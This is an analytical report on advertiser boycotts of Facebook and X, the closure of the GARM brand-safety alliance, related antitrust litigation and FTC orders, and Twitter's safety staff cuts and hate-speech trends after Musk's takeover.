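| Demand | What Facebook did | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Senior civil rights executive | Announced the post in July 2020 and hired Roy Austin as a vice-president in January 2021 | Civil rights audit |
| 2. Regular independent audits | Promised outside audits of its hate-speech figures and its controls for advertisers | Boycott |
| 3. Refunds for advertisers | No known change | |
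| 4. Removal of extremist groups | Acted against the Boogaloo movement that summer and banned QAnon, a conspiracy movement, in the autumn | Unclear for Boogaloo; election for QAnon |
| 5. Stricter rules on hate | Banned calls for harassment in July, later some Jewish stereotypes and blackface, and Holocaust denial in October | Mixed |
| 6. No recommendations for hateful groups | Stopped recommending groups tied to violence in September, and announced the same for all political groups in March 2021 | Election and its aftermath |
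| 7. Human review of hateful posts in private groups | No known change | |
| 8. Accurate voting information and no exemption for politicians | Promised labels on rule-breaking posts in June 2020 and ended the exemption in June 2021 | Boycott for the timing of the labels; Trump's suspension for the exemption |
| 9. Expert reviewers for identity-based hate | Replied that it already had trained reviewers | |
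| 10. Live help for people facing severe harassment | No known change | |

The boycott's clearest achievement was the promise of audits. Facebook included it in a note to its top advertisers on 26 June 2020, nine days after the campaign began, according to Stop Hate for Profit (2020). On 29 June the organisers warned that earlier promises of audits had lapsed "when public attention moved on". Wehner later told analysts that work with the Media Rating Council, which audits advertising measurement, and with an advertisers' alliance addressed some of the pausing companies' requests. But Facebook was slow to deliver the audits. It announced in May 2021 that the accounting firm Ernst & Young would audit its hate-speech figures, and the promised advertising audit was still unfinished that June.

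The NAACP attributes Facebook's civil rights post directly to the campaign's demands, but Meta (2021), Facebook's renamed parent company, wrote that it had created its civil rights team "as a result of the audit". The audit, a review of Facebook's effect on civil rights, had produced its first report in 2018, two years before the boycott. Fortune (2020) noted that the final report came out on 8 July 2020, while hundreds of companies were boycotting Facebook. Facebook would have found it awkward to reject the auditors' advice that week, so the boycott may have hastened the appointment. Still, the audit was a separate source of pressure, and more than 100 civil rights and social justice groups had contributed to it.

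The organisers didn't get quite the executive they had asked for, since Austin did not report to Facebook's most senior staff. The company was still working on the audit's other recommendations the following year. By its own count, Meta had implemented 65 of 117 recommendations and actions by November 2021, and another 42 were in progress or ongoing.

The election explains the autumn bans better than the boycott does. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook banned QAnon and Holocaust denial because the risk of violence and unrest had grown, according to Rev's *Facebook FB Q3 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020). He had an obvious reason not to credit the boycotters, but the timing supports his account, since the bans came more than two months after the pause and shortly before the vote. The ADL had also been asking for a ban on Holocaust denial for a decade. In January 2021, it tested enforcement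 by reporting explicit denial posts, found that Facebook hadn't removed any of them, and graded the enforcement a D.

Two other changes at Facebook mostly did not result from the boycott, despite their timing. Facebook removed 22.5 million posts for hate speech in the second quarter of 2020, more than twice as many as in the first, according to Axios' *Facebook steps up hate speech crackdown, removing 22.5 million posts in Q2* (2020), but that quarter ended on 30 June, less than two weeks after the campaign began. In late July, Facebook told advertisers about an expanded ban on praise for white nationalism, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Announces Additional Changes in Response to Advertising Boycott*. It had already announced steps against white nationalism the year before, alongside the auditors' second report.

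Regulators probably deserve little direct credit. Zuckerberg testified before Congress in late July, but Hill notes that governments took no part in the discussions between Facebook and the organisers. Zuckerberg said Facebook would not change its policies "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue", but that is hard to accept in full given the note of 26 June.

### What advertisers wanted

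Hill offers an explanation for why audits came first. Hill compares the boycott with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a body in which advertisers and platforms agreed on shared standards for harmful content. The study draws on more than 100 documents, including press releases, company filings and published interviews. Hill also interviewed eight people from advertising associations, activist groups and businesses, three of which had joined the boycott. These interviews took place between January and August 2020, so they are good evidence of motives at the time but not of what lasted.

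The organisers wanted Facebook to protect people from racism and to answer to the groups that suffered most from it. Advertisers, as represented by GARM, wanted to know where their advertisements ran, whether Facebook's figures were accurate, and whether they were getting value for money. One common complaint was that Facebook assessed its own performance. An independent audit would satisfy both groups, but live help for harassed users would not benefit advertisers. Hill found that the opposition to racism at the centre of the boycott did not appear in GARM's governing documents.

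In its public reply to the campaign on 30 July, Facebook cited its work with GARM as evidence that it was supporting advertisers. In Hill's account, GARM membership protected Facebook because the company could show that it met the industry's standards without agreeing to the organisers' demands.

Companies also had reasons to join beyond the grievances of GARM members. Hill's interviewees described pressure from their own employees and a fear that silence would suggest they didn't care about racial justice. For some, a month without Facebook was "something doable". These were reasons to be seen taking part in July 2020, but they gave companies little reason to check in 2021 whether Facebook had hired enough reviewers. Participants also found that the press soon went from praising them to looking for gaps in what they had done, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to stay away.

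Hill still concludes, reasonably, that the boycott added to the public criticism that moved Facebook to change.

### The organisers' case

Free Press, one of the organisers, argued in *What Pundits Get Wrong About the Facebook Ad Boycott* that critics were measuring the wrong thing, because the shift under way "isn't about revenues or profits or market valuations". It pointed to Reddit, Twitch and YouTube, which had recently removed racist content. At the end of July, the Stop Hate for Profit coalition called the pause "a warning shot" and said it had forced an unprecedented public examination of the harm Facebook did.

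King's research on boycotts supports the idea that reputation can move companies, since it found that media attention did more than lost sales to make them concede. Facebook initially lost roughly $60 billion in market value, but its share price had fully recovered by late July. In a consumer survey that MarTech describes, 68% of respondents either hadn't heard of the boycott or had no opinion about it. If reputation did move Facebook, it was probably its reputation among journalists, politicians and its own staff.

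A boycott may also influence companies it doesn't target. In June 2020, Reddit adopted its first site-wide hate policy and removed more than 2,000 forums, and YouTube banned six prominent white supremacists. In July, Twitter began removing posts that linked to hateful material elsewhere. In a review a year later, Stop Hate for Profit (2021) counted changes at other platforms among its biggest wins and said those companies had clearly hoped to avoid becoming targets. That may be right, especially for a platform with fewer small advertisers to fall back on. But the protests after Floyd's murder were also putting pressure on all of these companies, and the review offers no direct evidence of what their executives feared.

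The same review gave Facebook the lowest of four ratings, for making only incremental changes. This was a much harsher assessment than the organisers had given in July 2020, when they called their success "unmistakable". Twitter, YouTube and TikTok each scored one step higher than Facebook, and Reddit scored two steps higher.

### The advertisers' silence in 2021

Most companies came back quickly. Among clients of the advertising agency Tinuiti that had stayed off Facebook for all of July, about three-quarters returned in August. But *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago* (Abril, 2020) lists Verizon, Clorox, Coca-Cola, HP and Lego as still boycotting Facebook in November. Microsoft's spending on Facebook ads fell from an average of $5.1 million a month in the second quarter to almost nothing in the third. Lego, however, had moved some of its advertising to Instagram, which Facebook owns.

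In the year after the boycott began, total spending on Facebook rose to $15.3 billion by Pathmatics' estimate, from $12.9 billion the year before.

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on Facebook's internal documents. They reported that Facebook had let high-profile users break its rules and had ignored Instagram's harm to young women's mental health. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, testified before Congress. The documents were stronger evidence than the boycott's organisers had been able to offer in 2020, because they came from Facebook itself.

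Fortune contacted more than 30 companies that had joined the boycott, and nearly all declined to comment or didn't reply. Facebook's public ad library showed that Clorox and Adidas were advertising on the platform. Clorox, one of the longest holdouts in 2020, was running ads a month after the stories began. Fortune found only one company from the original boycott still campaigning, the clothing maker Patagonia, which had bought no Facebook ads since July 2020.

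Kirsten Martin, a professor of technology ethics at the University of Notre Dame, suggested that the new revelations were harder for people to rally around. Other academics thought the public now expected Congress to act. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, said advertisers keep returning to Facebook as long as they get good results.

Advertisers also had no campaign to join in 2021. The 2020 boycott had a public list, so a company that kept advertising risked awkward questions from its staff and customers. Nobody was keeping such a list in 2021, and the original organisers had no plans for another boycott. Jonathan Greenblatt, the ADL's chief executive, said they might revive the idea, but that changing Facebook would take a lot more. Facebook's revenue for the third quarter of 2021 was $29 billion, 35% higher than a year earlier.

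## The rise and end of a shared advertiser standard

The boycotts of 2017 and 2020 each pressured platforms for a few weeks or months. Advertisers also had a standing body, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which set shared standards for harmful content. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association, founded GARM in June 2019 and closed it in August 2024, days after X (formerly Twitter) sued over an alleged boycott. A judge dismissed X's case in March 2026, but the WFA has since promised not to revive GARM.

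### Why advertisers wanted a common standard

The advertisers that left YouTube in 2017 mostly made their decisions and demands separately, which suits a platform. If one brand wants no violence near its advertisements and another would settle for a discount, the platform can satisfy each of them cheaply. With a common standard, the platform faces one set of demands, and each advertiser saves the cost of writing its own.

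Large advertisers usually buy through agencies, so a standard would achieve little unless the agencies applied it. In 2023 six agency groups (WPP, Publicis, Omnicom, Interpublic, Dentsu and Havas) handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that agencies billed for media in the United States, or 52%. That figure, and much of what outsiders know about the standard's origins, comes from the *Complaint* (2026) against three of the groups by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. The complaint quotes internal emails that the FTC chose to support its case, so they are a partial record.

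According to the FTC, the six groups formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau in April 2018, inside the American Association of Advertising Agencies. One agency executive said they had agreed to "become one voice" and stop sending mixed signals. The bureau published a standard that September but could not make platforms follow it. A WPP participant compared the bureau to "a police force, but with no laws to apply". GARM, which included advertisers and was open to other kinds of companies, offered more leverage. The two bodies became partners in July 2019.

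### The floor and the risk levels

The standard sorted content into categories, such as online piracy, spam and "debated sensitive social issues". Within each category, a Brand Safety Floor described content that should never carry advertisements. A Brand Suitability Framework graded content above the floor as low, medium or high risk, and each advertiser decided how much risk to accept. A terrorist recruitment video would fall below the floor, while a news report about an attack might carry a risk that some brands accept. An airline might avoid stories about plane crashes that a clothing company wouldn't mind.

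In September 2020, GARM released its own version, which closely followed the bureau's categories. The agencies had asked GARM to make platforms commit to "absolute protection" from content below the floor. By October 2020, GARM had reported in a presentation that platforms, agencies and advertisers agreed on definitions.

From 2021 GARM also gathered the big platforms' figures on harmful content into a regular report. It covered how safe each platform was for users and advertisers, how well it enforced its rules, and how it corrected mistakes. The platforms supplied the figures themselves, a practice advertisers had complained about at Facebook in 2020.

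A platform could meet most of these demands with placement controls, because the floor determined where advertisements ran. It didn't require platforms to delete posts, so GARM did more for advertisers than for users.

Misinformation was the most contentious category, and GARM added it to the floor in June 2022 after two years of discussion. Almost every advertiser wants to avoid terrorist content, but people disagree about which news is false, often along party lines. In November 2021, GARM's leader had suggested including "willfully misleading" content in the definition, and gave the conservative website Breitbart's selective use of facts as an example. The FTC alleges that conservative publishers' advertising sales then fell dramatically, but its complaint gives no figures and doesn't separate the category's effect from other causes.

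### How GARM closed

The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee began investigating GARM in 2023. The committee's staff concluded in an interim report on 10 July 2024 that GARM's coordination probably violated antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that harm competition.

X sued the WFA and several advertisers less than four weeks later, on 6 August, alleging that a "massive advertiser boycott" had cost it billions of dollars, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk declares ‘war’ on advertisers with fresh lawsuit* (2024). X alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in November and December 2022, just after Elon Musk bought the company, and that dozens more substantially cut their spending. On 8 August the WFA said it would halt GARM's activities because it couldn't afford to fight the suit, according to Webster (2024).

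The standard remained in use briefly after GARM dissolved. The FTC says that four days after the dissolution, WPP told business partners it would continue to follow GARM's standards. Dentsu joined a research project that its backers presented as a continuation of GARM's work, then withdrew after further scrutiny from the House committee. Agencies could keep using the shared definitions with little consequence, but any visible attempt to rebuild the group drew attention from Congress.

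The FTC took up the matter after the change of administration in 2025. In May it sent subpoenas to 17 companies in the advertising industry. In June it allowed Omnicom to buy Interpublic for $13.5 billion on condition that the merged company not conspire to steer advertising towards or away from platforms because of their political content, according to CNA. Legal Newsline reported that the condition also covered any "practice" that steered money away from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoints. The merger closed in November.

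### Why the judge dismissed X's suit

Judge Jane Boyle, of the federal court in Dallas, dismissed the case on 26 March 2026 because X had not shown harm under antitrust law, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). A private company that sues under antitrust law must show antitrust injury, a loss that results from damage to competition, which typically involves higher prices or lower output. Losing customers to a rival is not enough, because competition is supposed to cause such losses. In a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented the food company Tyson, Boyle wrote that X's only alleged harm was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X".

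Boyle considered two ways a boycott might have damaged competition. One was that it served a rival platform. In an earlier case, a large hospital had wanted to shut out a competitor so that it could charge more. X had alleged that Pinterest, one of the defendants, benefited from the boycott, but not that Pinterest or any other platform was behind it, or that advertisers had agreed to take their money to a particular rival.

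The other possibility was that the advertisers had tried to control who else could deal with X. Boyle contrasted GARM with the retailers in an old Supreme Court case, who stood between suppliers and their customers. GARM didn't buy advertising space from X to resell, or tell X who it could sell to. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* quotes Boyle's conclusion that the advertisers "merely decided that they would not buy from X for their own advertising needs".

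Boyle didn't need to decide whether the advertisers had acted together, because she found that X's allegations would not amount to an antitrust violation even if they had. She refused to let X rewrite its complaint, reasoning that it was already 165 paragraphs long and X would have included more helpful facts if it had them. The dismissal was final for most defendants. X could in theory sue Ørsted, a Danish energy company, and some brands' foreign divisions elsewhere, because Boyle dismissed those claims only for lack of jurisdiction.

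### What the FTC orders forbid

On 15 April 2026, three weeks after X lost, the FTC and eight Republican-led states sued Dentsu, Publicis and WPP's media-buying business, and settled with all three the same day. The agencies admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC later reported that the court had approved all three orders. Havas settled on undisclosed terms in June, the last of the six groups to do so, according to MediaPost's *FTC* (2026).

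Press reports described the orders as a ban on common brand safety standards and exclusion lists, which are lists of sites where an agency won't buy advertising. The wording is narrower. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) bars Dentsu from agreeing with another agency to limit business with any American website, app or broadcaster because of its news or its political or social commentary. It also bars Dentsu from using lists of its own, or joining with outside groups, to direct clients' money on any of three grounds:

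- political or ideological viewpoints, including judgments that a story is biased or is misinformation
- whether a publisher follows journalistic standards set by an outside body
- commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion

An advertiser can still use any of these grounds, provided that it makes the decision itself.

| What Dentsu might do in the United States | Under the order |
|---|---|
| Agree with WPP to avoid a news site because of its political commentary | Forbidden |
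| Keep all its clients off sites that it considers sources of misinformation | Forbidden |
| Keep one client off those sites because the client expressly asked | Allowed |
| Offer that client's political exclusion list to another client | Forbidden |
| Keep clients off fraudulent sites | Allowed |

The order lasts ten years. For the first five, Dentsu must report each year how often publishers appear on exclusion lists that it applies at a client's request because of political ideology. A monitor oversees compliance for up to five years. Some clients may hesitate to ask for such a list if they know the government will count its entries.

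The order defines political viewpoints to include those expressed "in any content or by any person", which, read literally, covers extremist content such as a neo-Nazi video. The FTC would be unlikely to punish an agency for avoiding such a video, since its complaint treats sites associated with terrorism as an ordinary brand safety concern. But an agency's lawyers might still want each client to give an express instruction to avoid such content.

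### Whether the standard suppressed competition

In the FTC's theory, an advertiser hires an agency partly to balance safety against reach and price, since avoiding more sites means reaching fewer people and often paying more. In a competitive market, one agency might offer very strict exclusions while another offers better tools that avoid only the worst pages. If every large agency adopts the same minimum standard, none can lose a client to a rival with a better one. Advertisers then get worse service, and publishers that fall below the standard lose income.

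American courts can treat an agreement not to compete on quality as seriously as one on price, and a good cause doesn't excuse it. The FTC also has some damaging quotations. When the bureau began, a vice-president of the agencies' association said that on brand safety they "have to put competition aside". In 2021 GARM's leader emailed the agencies a joke from the film *Fight Club* about not talking about the club. The email doesn't prove a conspiracy, but it would have been uncomfortable to explain in court.

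The defence is that advertisers, as customers, may decide what to buy. GARM's members could accept or reject its standards, according to the WFA, and the risk levels above the floor left most choices to each brand. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* points out that in one of X's own exhibits, GARM's leader told an advertiser that such decisions were "completely within the sphere of each member". The WFA and the brands also argued that X had not identified who made any agreement, or when or where they made it.

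The FTC's evidence is also mixed, because some of it suggests that agencies were still competing on brand safety after the agreement that supposedly stopped them. In late 2019, more than a year after the bureau published its floor, Publicis staff planned a brand safety guide with "a lot more action" than WPP's, and one executive wanted to keep it from competitors. The FTC cites this to show that agencies naturally compete on brand safety.

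The theory is more convincing for misinformation than for the rest of the standard. Clients differ over which news sites they trust, so agencies could have competed by offering different misinformation policies. Hardly any client wants its ads on a piracy site, so a common rule against piracy takes away little choice. No court has assessed the theory, because the agencies settled. The FTC normally has five commissioners but had only two at the time. One had recused himself, so the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, cast the only vote for the complaint.

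Boyle's ruling doesn't refute the FTC's case, because the FTC made a different claim. X accused advertisers of conspiring against it, whereas the FTC treated advertisers as the victims of agencies that had stopped competing for their business. Private plaintiffs such as X must also show antitrust injury, which the FTC does not have to do.

### The settlement and the appeal

X appealed in April 2026. On 29 July it settled with the WFA, which said it had permanently discontinued GARM and would not revive it or create a similar programme, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). Neither side disclosed the other terms, according to TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026). X's appeal against the advertisers continued.

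The US Justice Department backs X's appeal and has told the appeals court that Boyle got the analysis of antitrust injury wrong (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that a boycott can cause antitrust injury even if none of the victim's competitors takes part, because a company is harmed directly when members of a trade association bargain jointly with it.

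The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, argues that Boyle treated two separate questions as one. It says a court should first assume that the boycott was illegal and ask whether X's losses came from the way the boycott reduced competition. The institute says X did allege antitrust injury under that test, because it claimed that a powerful group of buyers had stopped it from competing for their business. The second question is whether the boycott harmed competition at all, and the institute takes no position on it. X could therefore win the appeal on the first question and still lose the case.

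In early November, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* (Perlman, 2026).

### Why the pressure worked although X lost

The ruling came more than 19 months after GARM closed. Defendants have to pay lawyers from the start, so a weak lawsuit can close a small organisation long before a judge rejects it. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Musk, argues that X sued for this purpose, and cites reports that X threatened to add companies to the suit if they didn't advertise. X's motives are hard to establish from outside, but they would have made little difference to the suit's effect on GARM.

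GARM's members also had little reason to rescue it. A common standard saved every member some work and gave each a little more influence over platforms, but only the companies X chose to sue bore the cost of defending it. For the agencies, the government's involvement probably mattered more than X's. Omnicom needed the FTC to approve a $13.5 billion merger, which was worth far more to it than a shared definition of misinformation.

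In 2020, Facebook made concessions to a boycott that cost it very little. The WFA closed GARM over a lawsuit that X later lost. Both gave in to the threat alone, and neither cared enough about what it was giving up to wait for the outcome.

A company can still stop advertising on any platform, for any reason, and tell its agency to do the same. The FTC orders bind agencies, so they wouldn't prevent campaigners from organising another Stop Hate for Profit or advertisers from joining it. The legal risk for those advertisers depends partly on X's appeal. If the court revives the case, companies may have to consider whether a platform will sue them for joining a public boycott. A company that quietly moves its budget elsewhere will be much harder to accuse of conspiracy, but its departure will put less pressure on the platform because it will attract little press coverage.

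## Twitter after the 2022 takeover

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, took it private, and renamed it X the following July. Its advertising revenue fell by about half between 2021 and 2023, and most of the lost revenue had not returned by 2025. X kept cutting its safety staff despite this loss, whereas Facebook had made concessions in 2020 over a much smaller one, roughly 1% of a quarter's revenue.

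### The staff cuts

The most detailed figures come from Australia. In June 2023 the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to make the company report its staffing just before the sale and seven months later. These are the worldwide numbers from eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024):

| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
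| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The company cut a much larger share of its own employees than of its contractors. Losing four in five safety engineers may matter more in the long run than the 30% fall in total safety staff, because those engineers keep the detection software up to date.

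The figures don't include pay, or how many people worked on child safety, elections or spam. X said nobody worked only on hateful conduct at either date, because a broader team handled it. X also reported 111 trust and safety staff but more than 2,000 moderators in the Asia-Pacific region, so the regional staff total must exclude most moderators, and the worldwide total might too.

X's answers to eSafety also give some reason to doubt its record-keeping. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, several of the company's first answers were incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant, and it supplied better ones after the deadline. It had left some boxes blank in its response to an earlier notice about child sexual exploitation, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*.

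The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish counts of their moderation staff, so later figures for X are available. X's first report under the Act listed 2,294 people on its global moderation team, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). The number was 1,726 in X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) for the period to March 2024, and 1,275 in its report for the next six months. By the second half of 2025 it was 1,059. X states in its reports that its moderators work on cases from across the world, although Social Media Today describes these figures as counts of EU staff.

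The European counts seem comparable with the Australian ones, since 2,294 is close to the 2,356 moderators X had in May 2023. If so, X had 61% fewer moderators by late 2025 than Twitter had before the sale. Only about a fifth of that reduction had happened by May 2023, so most of it came after the advertisers had left, when a company trying to win them back with better moderation would have been hiring.

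After the sale, the median time X took to respond to user reports of hateful content rose from 10 hours to 12 for public posts and from 16 to 28 for direct messages. A heavier workload may explain part of the increase, because the totals X gave for Australia average about 3,100 daily reports of hateful conduct before the sale and 3,800 after it. X found a breach of its rules in fewer than 1% of these reports in both periods.

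### The withdrawals of 2022 and 2023

Just after the sale, Musk said that Twitter would form a content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints", and would make no major decisions on content or banned accounts until it met. General Motors paused its advertising within a day of the sale, without waiting for the council to meet, and General Mills and Audi had done the same by 3 November. On 4 November, mass layoffs began, and Musk blamed activist groups for a massive drop in revenue and threatened to name and shame the companies that had left.

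The promised council never met. On 25 November Twitter announced it was restoring banned accounts, and in December it disbanded its existing Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, without replacing it. By the end of May 2023 it had restored 6,103 accounts, which eSafety understands to be the figure for Australia alone. Of these, 194 had been suspended for hateful conduct, and Twitter gave none of them extra scrutiny on their return. The press reported a worldwide total of 62,000.

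Musk also tried to reassure people. On 23 November he said that hate speech was getting fewer views than before the purchase, but *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) points out that he didn't explain how Twitter had measured this. In June 2023 he handed the chief executive's job to Linda Yaccarino, who had run advertising sales at the broadcaster NBCUniversal.

Advertisers withdrew a second time partly because of Musk himself. On 15 November 2023 he endorsed a post that accused Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people. The next day Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, published screenshots of big brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. IBM, Apple, Disney and several other media companies stopped advertising. X sued Media Matters, alleging that the group had manipulated its feed to produce the placements. At a New York Times conference on 29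 November, Musk apologised for his post but told the departing advertisers, with an obscenity, to keep their money. He also said the boycott would kill the company.

Under a policy it called "freedom of speech, not reach", X began labelling many hateful posts and showing them to fewer people instead of deleting them. It told eSafety that it kept advertisements away from labelled posts and that these posts got 81% less reach than "healthy" ones. Between October 2023 and March 2024, in the activity covered by its European report, X labelled 475,708 posts for hateful conduct and removed 3,598. Software applied 92% of the labels.

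This combines a placement control with a limit on visibility. It does more for users than a placement control alone, provided the right posts are labeled. It is also much cheaper than employing reviewers, and it let Musk keep his promise to remove less content.

### Advertising revenue since 2021

Twitter stopped publishing quarterly accounts when Musk took it private. Its later results came out in May 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then X's parent, filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. MediaPost's *Musk's SpaceX Plan*, an article about that prospectus, gives these figures:

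| Year | Advertising revenue | Compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.5 billion | |
| 2023 | $2.3 billion | −49% |
| 2024 | $1.73 billion | −62% |
| 2025 | $1.84 billion | −59% |

Social Media Today, citing the prospectus, also puts advertising revenue for 2025 at $1.8 billion. Most of the decline came after the sale, since Twitter had earned about $2.2 billion from advertising in the first half of 2022 alone. Advertising revenue recovered slightly in 2025, but Social Media Today reports that it fell again in the first half of 2026.

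Twitter was more exposed to a boycott than Facebook because it had fewer small advertisers to fall back on. Arroyo (2025), in *New financials from Musk’s X debt sale show changing company*, describes it as heavily reliant on conventional blue-chip companies. Big brands could leave Twitter without losing much, because they could reach most of their customers elsewhere.

### What the safety cuts saved

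X hasn't published what its safety workers cost, so the estimate below of what it saved by having fewer of them assumes round, fairly generous costs per worker, including benefits and overheads. It covers moderators lost up to late 2025 and other staff lost up to May 2023, and assumes that the 4,062 includes the engineers and moderators.

| Staff | Jobs cut | Assumed yearly cost of each | Yearly saving |
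|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | 224 | $350,000 | $78m |
| Moderators | 1,661 | $50,000 | $83m |
| Other trust and safety staff | 625 | $150,000 | $94m |
| Public policy staff | 53 | $250,000 | $13m |
| Total | 2,563 | | $268m |

Advertising revenue was about $2.66 billion lower in 2025 than in 2021, a drop ten times the estimated saving. If every assumed cost were doubled, the drop would still be five times the saving. Much of the lost revenue was probably lost profit too, because showing one more advertisement costs a platform very little.

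On these numbers, keeping the old safety staff would have paid for itself if it had preserved about a tenth of the lost revenue. It might not have, because the staff cuts were only one of several things that drove advertisers away.

The order of events is the clearest evidence that staff cuts alone did not drive advertisers away. General Motors stopped advertising a week before the layoffs, so it was reacting to what it expected Musk to do. In November 2023, some companies left over a post by Musk that moderators were not going to remove. Restoring banned accounts cost almost nothing in payroll and may have alarmed brands more than a smaller engineering team that they couldn't see.

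Musk also cut nearly everything else. Most of the company's workers were laid off or resigned, presumably including many who sold advertising and looked after clients. Some users left for rival sites. The comparison year, 2021, was a very good one for digital advertising, and the market had weakened by late 2022. Nobody knows what Twitter would have earned in 2025 under its old management. Falling revenue may also have caused some of the cuts to X's moderation staff.

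### Measured changes in hate speech and fake accounts

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, measured English-language posts from the start of 2022 to 9 June 2023, a period that includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. From five random five-minute periods each day, the researchers collected posts containing any of a list of slurs. They then used Google's Perspective software, which scores how toxic text is, to remove milder posts and sexually explicit ones. In a random sample of 100 posts from before the filtering, they found 44 clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 from after it.

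For comparison, they collected posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell", because a rise in hate speech could simply mean that people were posting more.

| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hate posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Posts with the main transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +260% |
| Posts with the main racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
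| Posts with the main homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | about +30% |
| Baseline posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

The largest spike in hate speech came in April 2023, during a row over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Leaving out the peak week reduces the overall rise to 44%. The result also held when the researchers ignored reposts and when they used a different filter. Their earlier study had found that hate speech roughly doubled just after the purchase. They attribute the difference mainly to a common insult, dropped from the list because it often didn't target any group, and to a higher starting level in the weeks just before the sale.

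Weekly likes on hate posts rose by 70%. The comparison with ordinary posts is less certain, because the paper reports that likes on those posts grew by 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly averages imply 32%. Even if the 32% figure is correct, likes on hate posts grew about twice as fast. Most of the increase came from the greater number of hate posts, since likes per hate post rose by only 13%.

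This doesn't necessarily contradict X's figures on reach. X compared labelled posts with ordinary ones at the same time, whereas the study compared hate posts before and after the purchase. A typical hateful post can reach fewer people than an ordinary post while the total reach of hate speech grows. The study has no view counts from before the purchase, so it uses likes instead, which correlate only moderately with views (0.61).

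Before the purchase, Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that shared the same strings of hashtags, reposted the same things or posted at the same times. Each method found roughly 4,000 suspicious accounts among 3.1 million, and their posting didn't change significantly. A tool that rates how automated an account looks gave higher scores to 100 random accounts from after the purchase than to 100 from before it, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers gave more weight to busy accounts. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies or shares had been declining and began to rise. The methods make mistakes, and one flagged the National Basketball Association's account. Overall, there was no sign of the promised reduction, and weak evidence of an increase.

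The study can't show that the staff cuts caused the rise in hate speech. The increase began shortly before Musk took over, perhaps because users expected looser rules, and an American election soon followed. The hate speech sample is also small, at about 3,000 posts, and three slurs dominate it, so it misses coded language and most antisemitism. eSafety cites a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an extremism research group, in which weekly antisemitic tweets rose by 106% after the sale.

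Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said it was "almost inevitable" that a platform would become more toxic if it restored thousands of banned accounts while cutting safety staff. Her expectation is sensible, and the timing partly fits it. But X cut off the researchers' access to its data during the study, and their measurements stop in June 2023, before most of the moderators had left. The study therefore doesn't measure how the deeper cuts affected hate speech.

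### Why lost revenue didn't bring the staff back

Growth in other income, which could have made X need advertisers less, can't explain the original safety cuts. It may help to explain why X didn't rehire later, particularly since its posts had also become a source of data for Musk's AI company, xAI. X earned $91 million from data licensing and subscriptions in February 2025, according to Arroyo, which would be about $1.1 billion over a year. But Twitter already had more than half a billion dollars of such income in 2021, so the increase covers only about a fifth of the advertising gap. Subscriptions grew strongly in 2025, but by then X had been without most of its safety engineers for two years.

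Debt explains more, because Musk had bought Twitter partly with borrowed money that the company had to repay. By the end of 2024 the interest came to more than $1.3 billion a year, three-quarters of that year's advertising revenue. X reported nearly $1.5 billion in annual earnings before interest, tax and similar items, which leaves less than $200 million after the interest. Restoring the lost safety jobs would have cost about $270 million a year on the assumptions above, more than X had left unless advertisers came back quickly.

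Yet a company with heavy debts also has more reason to win back its customers, and $270 million is small compared with the revenue X had lost. X's finances improved in early 2025, when it raised almost $900 million from Musk and other investors. Its cash reached nearly $1.1 billion, up from between $120 million and $320 million over the previous year. If a shortage of cash had been the main obstacle, X should then have rehired some moderators, but their number fell from 1,275 to 1,059 by the second half of the year. This is only a partial test, because the interest bill had barely changed.

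Private ownership removed one source of pressure on Twitter. When a listed company's revenue halves, outside shareholders can sell their shares, sue the directors or back a rival candidate for the board. Twitter's outside shareholders couldn't do this after October 2022 because Musk had bought them out. But most private owners also want profits, so private ownership doesn't explain why Musk tolerated such a loss of revenue.

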